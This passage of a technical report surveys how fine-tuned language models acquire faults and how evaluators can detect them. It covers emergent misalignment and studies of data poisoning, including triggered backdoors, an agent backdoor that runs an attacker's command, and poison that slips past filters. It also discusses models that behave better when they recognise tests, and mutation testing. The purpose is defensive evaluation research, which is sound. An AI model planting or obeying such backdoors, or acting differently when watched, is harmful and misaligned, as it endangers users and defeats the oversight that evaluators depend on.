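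An evaluator who relied on the general questions would have seen almost no change in a model that gave discriminatory answers up to half the time.

Bakman and colleagues explain the effect as follows. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the output for an input x changes by ΔWx, so two questions with nearly the same internal representations get nearly the same change, even if it suits only one of them. They found that questions from the paired settings had very similar representations. When they made the representations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

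The test questions were written to resemble the training examples, so the percentages show what can happen but not how often. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above those of the original models.

Standard precautions didn't help much. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy dataset did not reliably reduce the fault, but adding 50 examples about users' privacy brought the rate back to its starting level. But to use that remedy, a developer has to guess which subject the model will get wrong.

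The retailer could have this problem even after deleting all 20 battery transcripts. Suppose several hundred of the remaining transcripts correctly tell customers to leave a new laptop plugged in until it is fully charged. The model might then give the same advice to someone whose laptop battery has swollen, even though the training data would contain no bad examples.

### Tests on ordinary datasets

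Researchers built most of these datasets to produce an effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the criticism that training a model only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for real training, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data. Experiments on datasets made for other purposes have produced much milder effects.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people: insecure functions from public software, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and defective questions and answers. Misalignment scores rose, but so did incoherence, and sound data of the same kinds had nearly the same effect. For example, one model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. After the researchers excluded models that were too often incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned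 for every dataset. They don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on five public datasets, covering medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. The usual judge reported misalignment after training on several of these datasets, but when Hao and Andrews read the answers, they found that many had been wrongly counted as misaligned. The model trained on fiction, for instance, answered serious questions in the style of a story. When they rewrote the judge's instructions to count only a general shift towards bad values, only traces of misalignment remained, in the models trained on finance and fiction.

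That rule is sensible for studying emergent misalignment but poor for deciding whether a model is safe. One of the answers that Hao and Andrews thought should not count came from the customer-support model, which said yes when a user asked whether it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. They attributed this to a loss of knowledge rather than a change in values. The user could be electrocuted in either case, and the model's training data was much like the retailer's.

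Bakman and colleagues looked for context confusion in Dolly, a popular public dataset of instructions and answers. They picked out 391 harmless examples in which the answer chooses between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these became more willing to say which *people* to avoid, for example when asked which group of job applicants would be unreliable. The increase was larger than for models trained on 391 Dolly examples picked at random. Because the researchers selected the examples for this feature, a developer who used the whole dataset might see a weaker effect.

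### Which kinds of smallness survive

A careful developer's mistake usually stays small in the sense that the resulting bad behaviour is rare across general questions. With ordinary datasets the rate was close to zero, and even with entirely malicious code most open models showed no consistent change. But a fault that is rare overall can be common within one subject, as it was for the models trained on data about farm animals.

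The number of bad examples is a weaker guide to the damage. A few accidental errors among thousands of sound examples seem unlikely to change a model's general character, although they can still teach it those errors. But having few bad examples doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small, because some models went wrong with none at all.

A small change to the weights does not guarantee small faults, since a rank-1 adapter on one matrix can cause broad misalignment. There is also no good reason to expect the behaviour to be mild, because the few bad answers in these experiments included encouragement to violence and advice that could kill someone. An evaluator who expects honest mistakes should therefore look for faults that are rare or confined to one subject, but should not assume they are minor.

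These experiments can't show how often real developers' mistakes are severe, because the researchers chose which mistakes to test. Nearly all of those mistakes concern the content of the data, whereas Kim and colleagues' list of common errors includes wrong learning rates and wrong numbers of epochs.

A survey of real fine-tuning failures could fill the gap if it began with a random sample of fine-tuned models. Customer complaints would be easier to collect, but they would miss faults that customers don't notice. A hosting provider would be well placed to run the survey because it has each customer's training data, the original model and the tuned one. Investigators would test every model in the sample on general questions, its intended task and subjects that resemble the task. When they found a fault, they would trace the cause, correct it and retrain, producing a faulty model and a corrected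 one, much like the pairs of files in Defects4J. They could then record all four measures for each fault: how many training examples were responsible, how far the faulty model's weights differed from the corrected model's, how often the fault appeared in real use, and how bad its worst consequence could be.

The sample would have to be large. If investigators found no severe faults in 300 faulty models, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of faulty models have one. If one model in ten were faulty, they would need to examine about 3,000 models to find those 300.

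## Can poisoned data put a large fault into a careful developer's model?

Training data often comes from strangers, such as contractors or people who write web pages. If one of them plants bad examples in it, an honest and competent developer can do everything right and still produce a model with a fault that the attacker designed. Budd and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case, because the model may be far from correct on the inputs the attacker chose even though the developer understands the task and means well.

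The risk depends on how much of the data the attacker has to control. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned only once bad health advice made up a quarter of the dataset. A careful developer would probably notice that much bad data, but would be much more likely to miss a few dozen bad examples in 100,000.

### Number or share

Earlier poisoning research usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

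The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule for making good use of a computing budget, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each run, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

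The poisoned documents made the models write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size. In all of them, 100 documents were too few to produce the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

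In another experiment, they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Their datasets contained ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that included the trigger paired with harmful answers. They varied the number of clean examples, from 1,000 to 100,000, independently of the number of poisoned examples, and ran each combination five times.

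A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The researchers fitted an equation to the results:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

Here S is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complies with, n is the number of examples in the dataset, and k is the number of those that are poisoned. To keep S the same as n grows, 0.86ᵏ × ln n must stay constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, so k must rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. By this equation, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well, so the exact figure is uncertain.

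The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. One of them, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. Given a similar but incorrect trigger, it behaved properly 93% of the time.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service produced the same pattern, although it took more poisoned examples than Llama did. In a version of the experiment that used the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size. In a dataset of 1,000, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A developer can therefore make a model more vulnerable through an ordinary choice of learning rate.

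The Llama experiment doesn't show whether thousands more refusals would have weakened the backdoor. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the hundredfold increase in clean data consisted of harmless instructions.

### What this does to random inspection

Suppose a contractor slips 100 poisoned examples into a dataset, slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the switch to German. A reviewer then reads 500 of the dataset's n examples, chosen at random. Each poisoned example has a 1 − 500/n chance of being left out of the sample, so the probability that all 100 are left out is about (1 − 500/n)¹⁰⁰.

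| Size of dataset | Poisoned share | Chance that the 500 include a poisoned example | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5% | about 30,000 |

The last column follows from the earlier rule that finding a fault with frequency p takes about 3/p samples. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of n, p is 100/n, so the reviewer has to read about 3% of the dataset, whatever its size. A larger dataset therefore gives the reviewer proportionally more to read but hardly adds to the attacker's work.

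This helps the electronics retailer, which has 5,000 transcripts. A member of staff who read 150 of them would probably come across one of the 100 poisoned ones, and could read all 5,000 in a few weeks. But the retailer can't inspect the text its original model was trained on, which somebody else collected and may never have published.

Seeing a poisoned example also helps only if the reviewer recognises it. A harmful answer to a harmful request is easy to spot, but a slightly biased product recommendation isn't.

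An automated filter can check every example, and many false alarms are acceptable because discarding 1% of the clean examples does little damage. But the filter may miss enough poisoned examples to do harm. If it catches 90% of them, it leaves 10 when the attacker planted 100, which may be too few to do harm, but 100 when the attacker planted 1,000.

### Faults that more clean data does dilute

The near-constant number of poisoned examples doesn't apply to every kind of poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to give models a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. In their tests, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

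General damage to a model's quality also depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained small models on text with a share ε corrupted and found that perplexity on clean text rose by a relative amount of roughly C × εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the amount of poison stays fixed and the dataset becomes ten times as large, this increase shrinks by a factor of about 10ᵃ, other things being equal.

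A plausible explanation is that clean examples counteract only some faults. Every good answer to an ordinary question trains the model away from general incoherence or bias. But ordinary examples almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so they do little to remove the behavior it sets off. If this is right, large datasets protect a careful developer mainly against faults that show up everywhere, which are also the easiest to notice, and much less against a severe fault that appears in one situation.

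### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic called it low-stakes in its summary of the 2025 study. The company said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, which aimed to make an AI agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. All the later training data was clean. The trigger was either ordinary text that a user's request might contain or a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the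 agent would read it.

| Weights | Success with ordinary text as the trigger | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a test request as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt was lower. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command. They also scored about the same as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

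A small, fixed number of documents was not enough to make this attack reliable. In one run of the 4-billion-weight model with the rare trigger, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time when 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study, it succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes of model on the same amount of text, so they didn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

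*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that affect a single task, also gives reasons to doubt that one number applies to every behaviour. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attacks' success fell steadily as the text the attacker wanted the model to produce got longer.

### Whether clean training removes the fault

A developer who trains further on clean data might remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Fine-tuning the poisoned Llama model on 100,000 harmless examples reduced its triggered compliance almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples that specifically taught it to answer in English brought the German switch's success rate below 30%.

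*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning created a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training afterwards deactivated it.

The agents' backdoor was much more persistent. In the 4-billion-weight model, when ordinary text was the trigger, the backdoor worked 92.0% of the time after clean instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the model received rewards for completing tasks.

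Results also conflict on whether larger models are harder to clean. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to prefer one company to its rival. With 0.1% poison, clean instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but under 15% in the two largest. Among the agents, larger models instead kept more of the planted behaviour. The kind of fault may explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, while the agents' fault was an action set off by a trigger. The two studies also differed in model sizes and clean data.

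A developer therefore can't tell whether a backdoor planted in the original model has survived later training without examining the finished model.

### Checking the data or the finished model

Screening the data can stop the fault before training, and it works well on poison that looks odd. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a word-frequency filter and an AI judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. The same two methods flagged less than 6% of the examples in the researchers' own attack, even when the judge had a full description of how the attack worked. Those poisoned examples looked like ordinary short answers and didn't mention the subject.

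The team tried 11 defences on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none stopped the attack consistently. But in most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the result is more relevant to a developer who gets a whole dataset from one untrustworthy supplier than to one who mixes data from many sources.

Auditing the finished models worked better. When the researchers asked the models direct questions, an AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with the standard attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did substantially worse on models that showed the attitude only after a trigger.

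*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a test for a developer or customer who has the original and tuned models but not the training data. It looks for poison that makes a model insert certain text, such as the name of a country, whenever it performs one task. The test gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then collects both models' answers on those tasks and searches for words or phrases that keep appearing in the tuned model's answers but never in the original's. If any of these appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the test flags the model.

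The main trial covered 108 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted text appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The test flagged 45 of these 53 models and identified the correct target task. It did the same for only 11 of the 55 models with weaker attacks, though planted text in half of a model's answers would still matter to its users. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models.

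The test depends on the evaluator guessing the right tasks to include. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. The test also did worse when the clean data covered more tasks, because harmless fine-tuning then changed the model in more places. It identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models with 20 clean tasks, but for at most 2 with 40 or 100. Testing ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much computing.

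The two kinds of check can also work together. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this fault, but some of the 378,341 preference pairs, which the developer had produced largely automatically, marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

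Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour by comparing the model before and after preference training. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely each pair's effect on the model's activations matched the change in behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for having an AI judge read it.

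This kind of tracing requires an example of the bad behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that, for a backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, a query matched the planted behaviour only if it included both the trigger and the harmful answer. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore has no example to trace, and finding the trigger by testing the model is hard.

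For a small dataset like the retailer's, reading the data is the protection that takes the least effort, and it should come first. Testing the finished model matters more as the dataset grows, and it is the only option for faults inherited from the original model. For agents, Hu, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking or restricting commands before they run, which could prevent the damage even if every earlier check missed the backdoor.

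### What evidence on real poisoning would change the priority

The poisoning experiments show what an attacker with access to the data could do, but not how often this happens. Anthropic argues that getting access is the attacker's main difficulty. Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get access by posting poisoned comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for one open dataset. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would end up in the dataset with a poisoned comment, so getting 250 poisoned documents into it would mean trying about 190,000 pages. That is feasible with automation, but the researchers posted nothing on real sites, where spam protections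 might have blocked the comments.

The most useful evidence would be a count of deliberately poisoned datasets in a random sample of real fine-tuning jobs. In the earlier invented example, mild faults caused an expected harm of $100 per model, and a deliberately harmful model did $1,000,000 of damage. If a poisoned model did the same damage, poisoning that affected one model in 10,000 would cause as much expected harm as the mild faults. To be 95% confident that poisoning is rarer than that, investigators would have to examine about 30,000 jobs with a method that could recognise poison, and find none. A handful of confirmed cases in a much smaller sample would justify making poisoning a priority.

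Data suppliers could also measure how well their customers' checks work by adding harmless marked examples to deliveries, with the customers' agreement, and counting how many remain when training begins. If most customers removed nearly all of them, evaluators could reasonably spend more of their effort on honest mistakes. The marked examples would have to be as hard to spot as real poison, or the test would overstate how well the checks work.

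## Do tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones?

An evaluator who plants only simple faults relies on the coupling effect, the claim that tests which catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones. If the claim holds for fine-tuned models, an evaluation built around simple faults would also give some protection against faults that nobody thought to plant. Software engineers have tested the claim on ordinary programs since the 1970s.

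A fault is complex here if it is made of several simple changes, regardless of how severe it is. A single edit reversed the electronics retailer's returns rule, and a fault made of ten edits might do almost no harm.

### Coupling among planted faults

Jia and Harman describe the best-known experiment, by Jeff Offutt. Working with three small programs, he developed tests that detected simple mutants, which are versions of a program with one change to the code. He then ran the tests on complex mutants, which have more than one change. The tests detected over 99% of the mutants with two changes and over 99% of those with three.

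The few complex faults that escape these tests can do so because one fault can mask another. The retailer's rule accepts a return if `days <= 28`. Changing only the symbol gives `days < 28`, which wrongly refuses a customer on day 28. Changing only the number gives `days <= 29`, which wrongly accepts one on day 29. Making both changes gives `days < 29`, which is correct for every whole number, so the masking does no harm here. Masking is dangerous when two faults cancel out on the inputs a tester tries but not on others.

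Offutt distinguished two versions of the coupling effect. The first is that tests that catch simple mutants also catch complex mutants, and his 99% result supports this. The second is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex faults in general, including the ones programmers actually make. His experiment can't establish the second version, because a real mistake isn't necessarily a combination of standard mutants.

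### Coupling to real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they isolated a faulty version and a corrected version that differed only by the fix. They prepared two sets of the developers' tests, one that missed the bug and one that caught it because of a single extra test. They then planted mutants in the corrected version. If the extra test killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to that mutant.

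By this measure, 262 of the bugs (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and judged that stronger or additional mutation operators could have produced mutants coupled to 32 of them. They found no operator that would help with the remaining 63. Fixing 37 of those meant modifying or rewriting a wrong or oversimplified algorithm.

Another four of the 63 depended on context. In one program, a programmer had read data directly in one place instead of calling the helper function that handled missing data. Other tests already killed every mutant in the helper function, so the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants.

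Part of the 73% comes from tests that reached more of the program. Extra tests that ran previously untested lines killed 28 more mutants on average. Those that ran no new lines killed two more on average, and about 40% of them killed none. Similarly, a safety evaluator's first few prompts on a neglected subject might catch many faults, whether or not anyone had planted mutants.

This measure also doesn't show whether trying to kill mutants leads testers to catch bugs. A test that caught the bug also killed a mutant, but someone who set out to kill that mutant might have written a different test and missed the bug. Just and colleagues partly addressed this in their other main experiment. They used automatic tools to generate 35,141 sets of tests and compared those that found a given bug with those that didn't. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could study this way, the sets that found the bug had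 significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets ran.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study at Google, covering 1,502 high-priority bugs in four programming languages. The researchers planted mutants in the lines affected by each fix. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, the earlier tests missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix caught.

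Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23. Some of these came from subtle changes in configuration, and others were errors in a higher-level specification. If the 50 are typical, about 14% of all the bugs were beyond the reach of mutation testing, which is close to the 18% in Just and colleagues' sample. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the right one.

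This limit matters when deciding whether to target small deviations, because a hostile developer also starts from the wrong aim. Neither study looked at sabotage, so a coupling rate of about 70% is at best an estimate for honest mistakes.

Google's records suggest that tests written for one planted fault also catch others. Whenever a programmer changed a file, reviewers saw planted faults (mutants) that the tests had missed, and the programmer could add tests to catch them. The more often a file had gone through this process, the fewer new planted faults its tests missed.

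Planting complex faults may not work better than planting simple ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) includes a preliminary experiment in which two language models wrote single and combined mutants for ordinary programs. The combined mutants had a coupling rate of about 51%, compared with 38% for single ones. But they were no better at detecting real bugs. Combined mutants scored 93% with both models, while single mutants scored 93% with one and 95% with the other.

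### The chance that one fault masks another

An early attempt to explain why masking is so rare, by K. S. How Tai Wah, models a program as a chain of functions that all have the same n possible inputs and outputs. In this model, about 1 in n complex faults survives one test, and about 1 in n² survives two. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce criticise the model as too restrictive, because real functions often have different numbers of possible inputs and outputs. They offer a simpler argument.

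Let a program f work in two stages, g and then h, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). One fault changes g to g′, and a test with input t catches it. The value g′(t) must then differ from g(t), because otherwise h would receive its usual input and give the usual answer. Now add a second fault, which replaces h with some other function h′. The test misses the combined fault only if

h′(g′(t)) = h(g(t)),

meaning that h′ happens to turn the wrong intermediate value into the right final answer.

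If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, nᵐ functions could take its place, since each input can lead to any output. Masking requires one particular input to lead to one particular output. That leaves m − 1 inputs free, so nᵐ⁻¹ functions would mask the first fault. If every function is equally likely, the chance of masking is nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n, and the test still works with probability 1 − 1/n.

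When h can return only yes or no, n is 2 and the second fault masks the first in half of cases. With n = 1,000, it does so in one case in 1,000.

Having several tests for the same fault makes masking much less likely. If k tests catch the first fault through k different wrong intermediate values, the chance that the second fault masks it on all of them is 1/nᵏ. Even with n = 2, ten such tests reduce the chance to 1 in 1,024. Wah's work also supports keeping more than one test that catches each fault.

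Real faults produce some functions more often than others. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this makes masking even rarer, because a small mistake in h leaves most of its outputs unchanged. The original h turns g′(t) into a wrong answer, so a slightly altered h probably will too.

Researchers tested this on 25 open-source Apache projects by undoing past changes one at a time and keeping each reversal that made a test fail. They then combined the reversals at random into 1,126 pairs. They estimated that 99.9% of the tests that caught a single fault still caught it when it was paired with another. In one project they combined as many as 64 reversals at once, and the estimate was still about 99%.

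These figures probably understate how often interacting faults mask each other, because two faults picked at random from a large program are often unrelated. The estimate also gives most weight to faults that many tests catch, and Gopinath and colleagues saw some masking among faults that few tests caught. In the BeanUtils project, an average of 4.8 tests failed when the faults were separate, but only 1.6 failed when they were together. An evaluator looking for subtle faults therefore shouldn't rely on the 99.9% figure.

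### Faults that can't be separated

The calculation applies only to separable faults, meaning that the affected code can be split into two stages with one fault in each. Gopinath and colleagues show that some faults aren't separable, using the example of a function that swaps two values. In Python, the swap is `x, y = y, x`, and a programmer could get either or both of the letters on the right wrong.

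| Version | Result for the values (1, 2) |
|---|---|
| Correct: `x, y = y, x` | (2, 1) |
| One letter wrong: `x, y = x, x` | (1, 1) |
| The other letter wrong: `x, y = y, y` | (2, 2) |
| Both wrong: `x, y = x, y` | (1, 2) |

With both letters wrong, the function does nothing. No two stages that only copy or rearrange the values could produce all four rows. A faulty first stage that led to (1, 1) would have lost the 2, so no second stage could then produce (1, 2). Gopinath and colleagues therefore treat the double mistake as a new simple fault that needs its own test.

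They also argue that separable faults can't combine to cause a failure on an input that the program handles correctly with either fault alone. If g′ passes on the same value as g for that input, h′ receives what it would have received without the first fault, so the answer is still right. Inseparable faults can cause such failures, because together they amount to a different function, which could fail on any input.

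A safeguard with a backup shows this, whereas the swap doesn't, because its three faulty versions all fail on the same inputs, namely any two different values. The retailer's website might show a fire warning if either a keyword filter or an AI classifier flags a customer's message. If both flag "my battery is swollen", a customer who sends that message misses the warning only when both are broken. If the two always flag the same messages, no test can detect the loss of just one. A tester who planted these faults one at a time would discard both as equivalent mutants.

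This can happen even if the website runs the two checks one after the other, with one fault in each stage. The argument about separable faults assumes that a wrong value from the first stage would show up in the final answer, but here a working second check hides the first check's failure.

### Whether the theory applies to a fine-tuned model

The 1 − 1/n result carries over to a fine-tuned model only if the faults are separable, the rest of the program stays fixed, there are many possible outputs, and the model doesn't behave differently when tested. None of these four conditions clearly holds. Applying them to a neural network is also an inference, because Gopinath and colleagues wrote about ordinary programs.

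Each layer of a network processes the output of the one before, so faults confined to different layers might be separable. But developers usually fine-tune many layers together, and every bad example can affect all of them. Even one kind of bad example can lead to failures on a broad range of unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Refusals could also fail in the same way as the warning with a backup. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and a certain dangerous request scores 5. Two different sets of bad examples each lower that score by 3. Training on either set alone leaves the score at 2, so the model still refuses, but training on both lowers it to −1, and the model complies. Effects in a real network may not add up so neatly, but this kind of interaction is plausible.

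Adding a second bug to a program leaves the other lines of code unchanged, but adding a second set of bad examples to a model's training data means training again, which can alter every trainable weight. A new random seed can also make a test miss a fault that it caught before, even when no other fault masks it.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, show how much this randomness can matter. They trained AI agents by trial and error on two simulated tasks, using 20 random seeds for each version. One fault added noise to the rewards of agents that were learning to balance a pole. When faulty agents were paired with sound ones, the faulty agent scored less than 90% of the sound agent's reward in only a quarter of the pairs for one learning algorithm. The fault was therefore missed under a rule that required this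 in at least 80% of pairs, but a statistical comparison of all the rewards caught it. Any measured coupling rate therefore depends on how a kill is defined.

A judge that records only "refused" or "complied" removes the advantage of a chatbot's huge number of possible answers, because it reduces every answer to one of two values. If the judge counts as part of the last stage, the number of possible outputs is n = 2, and a second fault would mask the first on half of the prompts that had caught it. This rate is inferred from the theory, and nobody has measured it. The true rate could be very different, because real faults don't produce the two values at random.

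A second fault that pushes every answer in the same direction would be worse than a random one. The retailer's model might become willing to explain how to bypass a battery's safety circuit, but also start answering every technical question by telling the customer to phone the shop. The judge would record a refusal each time, so testing ten prompts would be no better than testing one. If the retailer then trained the model to stop telling customers to phone, the dangerous answers would appear. The retailer would be more likely to notice a problem if the judge also recorded whether each answer was relevant and coherent.

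Finally, some language models can recognise test prompts, whereas an ordinary program's output doesn't depend on whether somebody is testing it. If a model behaves better on prompts it recognises as tests, its results on them are weak evidence about any fault, simple or complex.

### What counts as simple in a trained model

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, raise the more basic objection that the distinction between program and tests is less clear in machine learning. A tester is supposed to plant faults in the program and leave the tests alone. They compare training to a style of programming in which the tests are written first and the programmer revises the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained model to the program, and the training data to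 a set of tests.

On this view, someone who puts wrong labels in the training data has changed the tests rather than the program. Only changes to the finished model clearly count as mutation, and many of those are unrealistic. For example, a mutation tool might duplicate a layer of the network, which training software would never do by accident.

Panichella and Liem also doubt that the two assumptions behind mutation testing have a clear meaning for AI models. A model that gets every test example right may still not behave as people intended, so nobody can tell how close it is to being correct. Important human mistakes may not be small either. For example, a biased selection of data can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example looks wrong.

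The coupling effect has a similar problem, because researchers lack a good definition of a simple mutant. Retraining a model can change it considerably even without a mutation. One small training step can change many weights, and changing a single neuron (one of the network's computing units) may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Some changes to data, such as noise in a few pixels, may have no noticeable effect unless they occur in many places at once.

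Panichella and Liem recommend that researchers state explicitly what they count as the program, what they count as the tests and which part of the system they are testing. They also recommend working with experts to find out what realistic faults and tests look like, and investigating what makes a mutant small. Developers of machine-learning systems often replace a model entirely instead of revising it, and Panichella and Liem suggest that testing such a model only through its inputs and outputs may be more sensible.

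The objection to changing training data is weaker for safety evaluations. The retailer's safety prompts are separate from its transcripts, and a bad transcript is the kind of fault it wants the prompts to reveal. It can follow the first remedy by stating that the transcripts and training settings are the source of the program, the tuned weights are the program, and the prompts, judge and pass mark are the tests. It should also say whether it is testing the model alone or the whole website, including any filters.

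The lack of a definition of "simple" is a harder problem. One workable definition is that a fault is simple if it comes from a single kind of bad example or a single wrong setting, whatever it does to the weights. The retailer's 20 battery transcripts would then be one simple fault, and its 1,500 outdated returns transcripts would be another.

### How to measure coupling in language models

Researchers have begun to measure coupling in other neural networks. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared planted faults (mutants) with real ones from public collections. They trained each sound, faulty and mutant model several times. When a sound model is paired with a faulty one, a test input detects the fault if the sound model classifies it correctly and the faulty one doesn't. The input's killing probability is the share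 of pairs in which it detects the fault, such as 0.7 for 7 pairs out of 10.

From these probabilities, Ahmed and colleagues calculated two numbers. Coupling strength is the share of mutant-detecting inputs that also detect the real fault, and the other number measures how far the two sets of inputs overlap. If there were no randomness, and 40 inputs detected the mutant, 60 detected the real fault and 30 detected both, the coupling strength would be 30/40, or 75%. The overlap would be 30 divided by the 70 inputs that detect at least one of the two, or 43%. These two measures are the basis for their finding, mentioned earlier, that retraining produces more realistic mutants.

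That study compares mutants with real faults, not simple faults with combinations of them. Tambon and colleagues did combine faults, looking for combinations that are caught by fewer tests than the separate faults are. They report producing combinations with properties that could improve testing, even with few tests and few kinds of fault. Both studies used models much simpler than a chatbot. Jahan and colleagues experimented on language models but did not combine faults.

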